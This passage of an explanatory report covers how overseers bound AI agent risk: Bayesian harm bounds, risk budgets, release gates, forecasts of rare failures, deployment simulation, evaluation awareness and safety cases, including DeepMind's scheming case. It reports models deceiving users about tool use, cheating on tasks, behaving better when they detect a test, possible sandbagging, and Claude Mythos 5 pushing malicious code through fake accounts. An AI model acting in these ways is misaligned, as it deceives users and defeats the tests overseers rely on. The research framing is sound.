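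One objection is that nobody can define harm precisely enough. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world. Forbidding advice that the chatbot believes is harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. They reply that many systems need only a narrower specification, such as avoiding collisions, that a measurable proxy can often stand in for harm, and that a verifier can test several definitions at once. They think society should ideally decide by collective deliberation how much risk is acceptable. This reply is fairly convincing for a warehouse robot, but it leaves most of the problem unsolved for a general assistant. Koomullil's test shows that even conditions for nine file tools can have gaps.

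Another objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately, especially where people are involved. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee where knowledge is poor. It can also allow for a range of human behaviours, in which case the verifier must show that the system is safe under all of them. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. People might still be unable to inspect such a model, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that accuracy and interpretability may conflict. They add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and explicit assumptions help an overseer see what to question, though they can still be false.

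*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) suggests using many theories of the world instead of one. Each theory has a weight that reflects how plausible it is given the data, and each predicts a chance of harm for the proposed action. The checker ranks the theories by weight. It keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm that any remaining theory predicts.

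| Theory | Weight | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 50% |

The weighted average is 0.68%, below the 1% threshold for approving the code merge discussed earlier. With α at 5%, the checker keeps A and B, and the bound is 1%. With α at 0.5%, it also keeps C, and the bound rises to 50%. The average is the right number to use if the overseer trusts the weights, while the cautious bound protects against an unlikely theory being true.

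Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm stays within the bound at every step of the run. The cases don't need to be exchangeable, so the result applies even when the agent's actions change what it observes. But the true theory must be among those considered, and α must be smaller than δ times that theory's initial weight. With 1,024 theories of equal initial weight and δ at 5%, α has to be below about 0.005%. An α that small usually means keeping many pessimistic theories.

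Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated game with 1,024 theories, in which an agent picks from ten options and a reward above a set level causes an explosion. With a very small α, the checker rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With a large α, it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Values in between performed much like the weighted average. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution and the amount of computation required among the open problems. They also warn that the data may not distinguish a theory of when harm occurs from a theory of when someone records it, because the two make the same predictions until someone, possibly the agent, tampers with the records.

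### How small risks add up

Even perfect knowledge of each action's risk did not make the game safe. Bengio and colleagues included a checker that knew the true probabilities, and explosions were still common when it allowed actions with up to a 10% risk. At exactly 10% per action, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is about 93%. For n independent actions that each have a risk p, it is

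1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each action has a 0.1% risk of failure, 1,000 independent actions have a 63% chance of at least one failure. If the failures aren't independent, that chance could be as low as 0.1%, when they all happen in the same runs, or as high as 100%, when no two happen in the same run. An overseer who doesn't know how the failures are related can use the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate risks. To keep that chance to at most 1% over 1,000 actions, the overseer can limit the risk of each action to 0.001%.

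Showing that the failure rate is this low takes a lot of data. A conformal method would need at least 99,999 calibration cases. To claim the rate with 99% confidence from tests alone, an overseer would need about 460,000 tests without a failure. Proofs have an advantage because a valid proof that an action meets its preconditions is as good for the thousandth action as for the first. However, the risk that the conditions or the world model are wrong accumulates over many actions. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

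Some harms occur only if several steps go wrong, so it matters whether errors cluster, as in the debate safety case. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a hidden factor that makes all the steps go wrong in the same runs. If two steps each have a 1% risk, the risk that both go wrong is then also 1%, a hundred times higher than if the steps failed independently. The limit on each step's risk therefore has to hold given everything that has happened so far.

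Risk also grows faster if an agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a dangerous task with four stages, where the agent has failed all ten tests at each stage. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, this record supports 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1% over up to 169 attempts at single stages. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports the same claim for only 10 attempts.

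### Spending a risk budget

A risk budget sets a limit for the whole task and divides it among the steps. *CENTRY* (2026) uses an equal split, which is easy to apply when there is no reason to favour any step, but may be inefficient. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) notes that giving more of the budget to harder steps may work better in practice. Suppose a task with a 1% budget consists of 990 file reads and 10 payments. If each read gets 0.0001% and each payment 0.09%, the total is 0.999%. Each payment then gets 90 times what an equal split would give it, which makes it much easier to certify.

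Often nobody knows in advance how many actions a task will take. Molly Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, proposes deducting from the risk budget as the agent works. Reasoning and experiments inside a secure sandbox use none of the budget, because they can't cause the harm in question. Before the agent takes an action that could, a controller deducts a bound on that action's risk. With a 1% budget, it might deduct 0.3% for a software release and 0.5% for a data transfer. It would then have to refuse an action with a bound of 0.4%, because only 0.2% is left.

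The chance of any harm stays within the budget even if failures are related and the agent changes its plans as it learns. This requires each bound to be valid given everything known when the controller approves the action, including why the agent chose it. Suppose half of all possible requests are harmless and the other half have a 0.2% risk. Deducting 0.1% from the budget for each approval is right on average. But if the agent asks for approval only in difficult cases, all its requests may come from the risky half. Ten approvals would then use up a 1% budget while their risks add up to 2%.

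SafeCommit's 5% is an average of this kind, so a controller can't simply deduct it for each action. Bengio and colleagues' bound is closer to something a controller could deduct for each action, because it holds at every step of a run simultaneously. The controller could deduct δ once at the start and then the bound for each action, if the bounds were small enough to be useful.

The checker can also introduce selection. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), the system compares each step's estimated risk with the remaining budget. If the step would exceed the budget, the system draws another action and tests it. This lets the agent continue, but if the estimates contain errors, repeated draws favour actions whose risk the system underestimates.

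Agents that create other agents must divide the budget among them, because copying it would multiply the total risk. The number of agents with authority to act matters more than the number created. In Wang's model, if each authorised agent creates ten helpers and one helper in 20 receives authority, there are two authorised agents on average, including the original. If one helper in eight receives authority, each authorised agent produces more than one other authorised agent on average. The chain may then never end, and reducing the risk per agent can't bring the total risk close to zero.

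An overseer can avoid dividing the risk budget among actions by calibrating on whole tasks. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) does this with a form of conformal prediction that limits the expected loss over a complete run. Actions within a run can depend on one another in any way, as long as whole runs are exchangeable. The overseer gets one limit for the task without adding up hundreds of small risks, but that limit still holds only on average over tasks.

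## What do test results before release say about what will happen after it?

A checker can test an agent's actions as they come, but an overseer has to decide whether to release the agent before it takes any of them. Test results are the main evidence at that point. They put an upper bound on the rate of later failures only if later use resembles the tests, users get the same system that the testers ran, and the system behaves in use as it did in the tests. Even then, the bound is often too loose to settle a decision that depends on rare failures.

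### What goes into a benchmark score

A benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of tasks, so it depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the system. In use, the code-writing agent from the earlier example has an error rate of 4.1% on database changes, 0.1% on all other changes, and 0.5% overall. A benchmark with equal numbers of each would give 2.1%, and an overseer with a 1% threshold would refuse every merge. A benchmark without database changes would give 0.1%.

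Testers often choose an unrepresentative mix of prompts on purpose. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI builds from real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Tests like these are good at finding weaknesses, but a 10% failure rate on them doesn't mean 10% of ordinary conversations will go wrong.

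Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, list four mismatches that can stop accurate data from supporting a claim about a system. They write mainly about crash and mileage reports for self-driving cars, but the same mismatches affect benchmarks. For a score to limit later failures, these conditions must hold:

- The grade measures what the overseer cares about. Code can pass all its tests and still contain a security flaw.
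- The overseer knows how many uses will follow. A rate of 0.1% means one failure in 1,000 uses but a million failures in a billion.
- The tasks have the same mix as real use, including any users who will try to make the system fail.
- The graders catch the failures that occur.

For test results to hold after release, the system itself must also meet three conditions. Users must get the version that the testers ran, with the same instructions and tools. It must not have been trained or adjusted on the test tasks. And it must not behave differently because it is being tested. This last condition has become the hardest to check.

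### No failures in 3,000 tests

Imagine that all these conditions hold and a system completes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰,

which is about 5% when p is 0.1%, and smaller for any higher rate. The overseer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. For n tests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n.

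At a failure rate of 0.1%, a million uses would produce about 1,000 failures. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't rule out 1,000. Showing that the rate is lower would take far more tests.

| Claim about the next million uses, with 95% confidence | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 failures expected | 3,000 |
| Fewer than 10 failures expected | 300,000 |
| Fewer than 1 failure expected | 3 million |
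| At least a 95% chance of no failure at all | 58 million |

If a single failure is unacceptable, the overseer needs the claim in the last row, but few developers could run 58 million realistic tests of an agent whose tasks take hours.

Small departures from the conditions loosen the bound. If the grader detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 0.2%. If the 3,000 runs are really 300 tasks with ten attempts each, the system could still fail every time on almost 1% of tasks. One failure in 3,000 independent tests raises the bound to 0.16%. The developer will probably fix the cause, but rerunning the same tests without a failure doesn't restore the 0.1% bound, because the developer has adjusted the system to those tests.

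### From held-out cases to a release gate

Developers usually have something to choose before a release, such as which model to use or how often a person checks its work. The option that looks best on one set of cases owes part of its lead to luck with those cases. A release gate corrects for this with held-out cases, which play no part in the choice:

1. Choose a rule for running the system, using a set of development cases.
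2. Freeze the rule.
3. Run it on the held-out cases and calculate a lower confidence bound on its success rate.
4. Release the system only if the bound reaches the target. After a failure, a revised rule needs new held-out cases.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tried such a gate on 16 AI agents that audit patient records. Each agent receives a record and a question, for example whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It returns a verdict and states how confident it is. The hospital accepts the verdict if the confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise sends the case to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

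R = c × a + (1 − c) × 0.9,

where c is the share of cases accepted without review and a is the agent's accuracy on them. The 0.9 is an assumption that clinicians get 90% of the reviewed cases right.

Chatrath and colleagues used 375 cases to choose each agent's threshold and another 375 to test it. The table gives results for six of the agents, with a 76% target and a 95% confidence level. The last column shows the lowest success rate among clinicians at which the rule would still pass.

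| Agent | Sent to a clinician | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Passes | Clinician success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% | Yes | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | Yes | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No | None is enough |
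| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Yes | 76.0% |

GLM-5.2 would have passed if the gate had used the estimate instead of the lower bound. Gemini 3.1 Pro passes only because its rule sends every case to a clinician. Its estimate and lower bound are both exactly 90% because they come entirely from the assumption about clinicians. GPT-5.6-Luna's pass also depends heavily on that assumption, and it would fail if clinicians got 88% of cases right.

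Models with similar benchmark scores can need different amounts of human review. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are 72.5% and 72.8% accurate on the development cases, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more human review to pass because its stated confidence is worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Most rules that only just reach the target on the development cases fail the held-out test. Part of their development score is luck, and with 375 held-out cases the lower bound is about three percentage points below the estimate. A rule with a true reliability of exactly 76% should pass no more than about 5% of the time. Chatrath and colleagues therefore chose rules that beat the target by five points on the development cases. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of these rules passed, compared with 46% without the margin. The margin leaves the held-out test equally strict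 but requires more human review.

Chatrath and colleagues stress that a pass is still a claim about the average case. The wrong audits could therefore all concern the sickest patients. The framework allows an extra limit on severe errors, but the hospital has to define it. The 95% confidence applies to each agent separately, so it doesn't hold for a hospital that tests all 16 and deploys whichever one passes.

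Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, correct for choosing among many rules. In their set-up, one model answers a question and another scores the answer and suggests improvements, for up to ten rounds. A rule sets a minimum score and a maximum number of rounds. The organisation releases the first answer that reaches the minimum score, and an expert takes over if none does. Three possible minimum scores and ten possible round limits give 30 rules.

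Before deployment, experts grade a sample of the answers that the rules would release. For each rule, the method calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were 5%, the most the organisation will tolerate. If the experts find no errors in R answers, that probability is 0.95ᴿ, so 45 flawless answers are enough to approve a single rule with 90% confidence. With 30 candidates, a bad rule is more likely to pass by luck, so the method requires more flawless answers, such as 88 for a rule that allows all ten rounds. Among the approved rules, it selects the one that seems to leave the least work for experts. Cho and Sun prove that, with at least 90% probability, no more than 5% of the answers released under the selected rule are wrong.

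A test of the method used 8,495 questions about financial reports, with checked benchmark answers in place of expert grades. With 1,000 graded answers, the method approved a rule in only 3 of 30 repetitions, and the AI handled 2.5% of questions on average. With 5,000 graded answers, it approved a rule in 29 of the 30, and the AI handled about 24% of questions. Around 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. A simpler rule, which released an answer after five consecutive scores of at least 0.95, let the AI handle 77% of questions, but 5.7% of those answers were wrong.

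The amount of evidence needed to approve a system depends on how far its true error rate is below the tolerance. In simulations, 600 graded answers were enough when the gap was five percentage points, but a gap of one point took 16,300. The number grows with the inverse square of the gap, and Cho and Sun prove that no other method can avoid this. On a set of harder questions, the best rule had an observed error rate of 1.5%, but the method never approved it at a 5% tolerance, even with 800 graded answers. The method can therefore fail to approve a good system because too few answers have been graded.

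The guarantee applies only if both models, and the way they run, stay fixed after the test and later questions come from the same source as the test questions. If a supplier updates either model, the organisation has to collect new grades.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A pass-or-fail test doesn't show how close a model came to failing. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might still comply one time in a hundred. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. They use the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast how risky the riskiest query will be in a much larger deployment.

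The forecast relies on a pattern among the riskiest queries. If q is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, −ln q tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. In the invented example below, it halves each time. The tester measures the first two rows and extrapolates the rest.

| Number of queries | −ln q | Riskiest query's elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
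| 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 1.25 | 29% |

If the other risky queries follow the same pattern, a test that takes one answer to each of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of revealing a failure, while 100,000 queries in use would produce about four failures. The actual method transforms the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test so that this pattern becomes a straight line, then fits a line to them.

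Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query in 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, including tests with only 100 queries, 72% were that close. About 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries.

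Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways to give the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled many answers to each query and checked them for useful instructions. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one query would produce useful instructions in more than half of its attempts.

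An overseer can't treat these forecasts as upper bounds, because a third of them are too low. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, multiplying each one by ten would have given a number at least as high as the true value at least 86% of the time. That safety margin is usable for some decisions, but it would also make many acceptable systems look dangerous.

The method also assumes that queries after release will be of the same kind as those in testing, only more numerous. Attackers adapt their requests to what works, and users find new uses for a more capable model. Jones and colleagues leave both problems to later work. Their largest deployments were about a thousand times the size of the tests, while popular models receive billions of queries a day. They expect the pattern to continue at that scale, but nobody has the data to check.

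### Replaying real conversations

One way to get realistic queries is to reuse real ones. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI call their version of this deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, using an automated audit.
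4. Measure how often each known kind occurs, and use that rate as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same measurements to real conversations and compare.

They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use. They fixed these forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

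The simulations were good at predicting the direction of large changes. When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulations correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 84% of cases. In the cases where they could be compared with OpenAI's difficult-prompt tests, the simulations were correct 92% of the time and the tests 54%, little better than chance.

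On average, the simulations predicted the rates no more accurately than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed substantially, but for only 3 of the other 9. Assuming no change is hard to beat on average because many rates barely move between releases, but an overseer who relied on it would never get a warning that a new model is worse.

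The largest error involved GPT-5.4 sometimes using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. An overseer with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have approved the release based on the forecast, and the real rate would have been more than three times the limit. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools respond. They calculate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly.

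The same behaviour is also the best evidence that the audit can find new problems. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit would have caught it before that release if OpenAI had been using the method. But this is one example of a fairly common behaviour, so it is little evidence of how well the audit would find rare ones. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. New abilities can also lead to failures that old conversations would never provoke.

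Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues gave another model the original run, a copy of the code from that time and records of past tool calls, and had it imitate the tools' responses. Another model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of these materials.

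Outside auditors can't use private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from these chats were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 64% of comparisons. Such forecasts could help an outsider spot large differences between developers' models, but they are weak support for approving a release.

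### When the model can tell that it is in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes this, even a large and representative set of tests could be misleading about its behavior after release.

Most tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort complete records of its own runs into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Because GPT-5.2 can tell traditional tests from real use, an overseer can't assume that the two are exchangeable for the model. GPT-5.2 labelled replayed conversations as tests at a rate much closer to the rate for real conversations.

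Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. The alignment tests look for deception, cheating and similar behaviour. In 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the group of tests, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations.

Newer models consider far more often that they might be in a test. When the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Anthropic uses a stricter measure, which draws on signals inside the model as well as what it writes, and counts a case only if recognizing the test seems to have shaped a specific choice. By that measure, the share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus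 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

An overseer can't rely on models to disclose when they recognise a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes AISI experiments in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

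There is less evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers only one change to the prompt in one kind of task. The task was still an obvious test without the line, so the 34% may not reflect how often the model would cheat in real use.

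A clean test record could be much weaker evidence if the model can tell when it is being tested. As a rough worst case, suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of cases and behaves perfectly in all of those, whatever it would do in real use. Only about 120 of 3,000 clean tests would then be informative, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 2.5%, or from 1,000 to 25,000 failures per million uses. The effect is probably smaller, since a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would in real use, but the overseer needs evidence of that. Picking out the 120 tests and relying on those alone isn't a reliable alternative, because the model may hide its suspicion and the tests it fails to recognise may be unusual in other ways.

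For the same reason, better results from a new model are hard to interpret. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software belonging to real people outside the test. Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains this. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but it may not if the models behaved better because they were aware of being tested.

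Bad behaviour in a test is harder to explain away. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the possible defence that the model misbehaved only because it believed nobody real could get hurt. They recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

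Models are less likely to recognise a test built from replayed conversations, but these conversations mostly contain ordinary situations. Testing whether an agent would steal a password or disable its monitoring usually requires an artificial opportunity, and models recognise this kind of test most easily. Overseers can check how much recognition matters by running the same test with and without signs that it is a test, as peralice did. A good score on the recognisable version is weak evidence for a release if the results differ. If the results are the same, overseers can trust the score more, though the model may have recognised both versions.

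## What does a safety case add to the evidence beneath it?

A safety case adds an argument that connects the evidence to a particular decision. A test report gives a failure rate, but it rarely states which decision the rate should support or what else must be true for it to apply. A safety case sets out these steps so that other people can check them. The argument adds no new evidence, so if the tests are weak, the conclusion is weak too.

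*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases back to the UK nuclear industry, which formally adopted them in 1965. A typical case starts with the claim that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Subclaims break this into parts that are easier to support, and evidence such as test results supports the lowest ones. The people writing the case also record defeaters, which are reasons a step might fail. They can answer a defeater with more evidence, narrow the claim to avoid it, or leave it open and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

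### A safety case for the code-merging agent

Suppose a company wants to let its agent merge changes once they have passed an automated check and a human review. A change that fails either one goes back for repair. The safety case's top claim is that, over the next three months, at most 1 in 10,000 merged changes will be bad.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.5% of the changes the agent writes are bad | An audit of its past changes | Future work may involve more database changes, which go wrong more often |
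| The check catches at least 90% of bad changes | A test with flaws that engineers planted | Planted flaws may be easier to catch than the agent's own |
| Reviewers catch at least 80% of the bad changes that the check misses | A trial with planted flaws | Reviewers may tire, or trust the agent's explanations |
| The agent can't alter the check or skip the review | A record of its access permissions | An engineer may widen its access to save time |

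The top claim follows by multiplication:

0.5% × 10% × 20% = 0.01%.

The third subclaim has to be about the changes that the check misses. Suppose the company tested its reviewers on bad changes of every kind and found that they catch 80%. If the reviewers and the check both catch obvious flaws and miss subtle ones, the reviewers may catch nothing that gets past the check. The rate of bad merges would then be 0.05%, five times the claimed figure, even though both test results are correct. Separate reports on the check and the reviewers could easily omit this problem, because it arises only when someone combines their results.

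The authors also list what would void the argument, such as a new version of the model or wider permissions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) drafts a much fuller case for an imaginary robot maker, RobotCorp, that uses an AI coding agent. After any update to its model, supporting software or permissions, the agent may propose changes but not merge them until the company has repeated the tests. A test that the agent wrote for its own code doesn't count as evidence until someone confirms the result independently, and a checking tool that it helped to build doesn't count as an independent check.

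Any weakness in the evidence weakens the conclusion. If the 90% figure comes from a test in which the check caught 18 of 20 planted flaws, the company can be 95% confident only that the check catches at least 72% of flaws. Using 72% instead of 90% raises the limit on bad merges from 0.01% to 0.028%.

The top claim is still an average over all merges. About 4.1% of database changes are bad before any checks. If the check and the reviewers catch the same share of bad database changes as of other bad changes, 0.082% of database merges will be bad, eight times the overall rate. That is below the overseer's 1% threshold, but the overseer can't tell this from the top claim alone.

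### DeepMind's argument that its model couldn't scheme

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind didn't try to prove that its model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no such aims, which would have been much harder. It argued instead that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if it had them. Stephen Barrett also led an external review of this case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which appeared in April. The argument has two branches:

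1. To cause severe harm, a model with hidden aims would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If the first branch is right, it is enough to show that the model lacks either ability. DeepMind supported this branch by comparing the model to an employee. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people to succeed.

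For the second branch, DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. One stealth test required the model to break a rule and hide that it had done so, and another to get forbidden content past a monitor. In most of the awareness tests, the model could complete its task only by noticing and changing a setting that blocked it. The model did poorly on those two stealth tests and didn't reliably pass the awareness tests. DeepMind expected the argument to hold for the model's immediate successors for up to four months.

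### What the external review found

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind beyond a clarification of the top claim at the start and comments on a draft near the end. They used a method called Assurance 2.0, in which reviewers accept a claim only when no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then listed ways the model could cause severe harm, searched every step for defeaters (reasons to doubt it) and wrote counter-cases, which are arguments that the original case does not justify its conclusion. They set out to show that the model was unsafe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for support for their own conclusion.

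The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as research. The document that accompanied the model cites the case, but DeepMind's later safety framework calls its approach to this kind of risk exploratory. If DeepMind relied on the case, someone there must have accepted its open defeaters as a tolerable risk. If not, the decision depended on reasons that outsiders can't check.

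DeepMind had also left the scope of the claim unclear. It didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers settled on losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. And it didn't explain whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products with billions of users.

The reviewers offered two accidents as evidence against the first branch. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Ordinary human oversight failed in both cases, although nobody was trying to evade it. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers'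 own threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage is a strong counterexample. Controls that miss an honest mistake would probably also miss a deliberate error that looks like one.

The second branch had less evidence behind it than the number of tests suggests. Nine of the eleven awareness tests checked essentially the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They thought that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the branch and that two others counted slightly against it. In one of those two, models swayed people's decisions without being detected 35% to 56% of the time.

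The reviewers asked how much more likely these results would be if each claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model does badly on tasks like these, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities in real use. DeepMind had mainly tested the model by itself. In real use, it may have memory, tools and detailed instructions, which can supply knowledge it couldn't work out alone.

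The tests also couldn't distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that hides it by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did nothing to rule it out. A model aware enough to recognise such a test would be able to fail it deliberately and would have a reason to do so.

The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. DeepMind maintained that its case would hold in the near future, but it didn't estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers concluded that the case had important gaps, but they attributed these to the state of the field and praised DeepMind for setting out its argument openly.

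They judged the case by the standards for a high-stakes deployment decision. Some of their complaints, such as the lack of a formal hazard log, seem harsh if DeepMind meant the case as research, but the problems with the tests matter either way.

The review also shows that a safety case can open assumptions to outside scrutiny. DeepMind had stated that severe harm requires both abilities, so outsiders could look for counterexamples. If it had published only the test scores, readers might never have known that its conclusion depended on that assumption.

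### What doubt about the argument costs

Even a good safety case leaves some doubt about whether its argument is right. Suppose an overseer is 99% confident in the code-merging case. Bishop and colleagues give a worst-case formula, x + y − xy, where x is the overseer's doubt, here 1%, and y is the claimed rate of bad merges, here 0.01%, a hundredth of the 1% threshold. The formula assumes that every merge goes bad if the claim is false. The chance that the next merge is bad could then be as high as about 1.01%, which is above the threshold, so a cautious overseer would refuse to let the agent merge.

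Nearly all of this bound comes from doubt about the claim. Even if the claim were one bad merge in a billion, 99% confidence would still give a bound just above 1%. With the original claim, the overseer would need 99.91% confidence to bring the bound down to 0.1%. More tests of the agent may therefore matter less than finding out whether the reviewers catch what the check misses.

Doubts about separate subclaims can also add up. If the overseer is 99% sure of each of the four subclaims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 4%, and the bound would then be about 4%. To get the bound below the 1% threshold, the overseer would need to be about 99.75% sure of each subclaim, unless they could show that the doubts overlap.

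Bishop and colleagues admit that the bound is too pessimistic to be useful when it rests only on someone's initial beliefs, although a record of use without failures can lower it quickly. They also warn against using it to calculate the risk over many uses. Compounding 1.01% over 1,000 merges would imply that at least one bad merge is almost certain, but under the same worst-case beliefs the chance is about 10%. This figure combines about a 9.5% chance of a bad merge among 1,000 independent merges if the argument is right with the 1% chance that the argument is wrong, which is counted once rather than for each merge.

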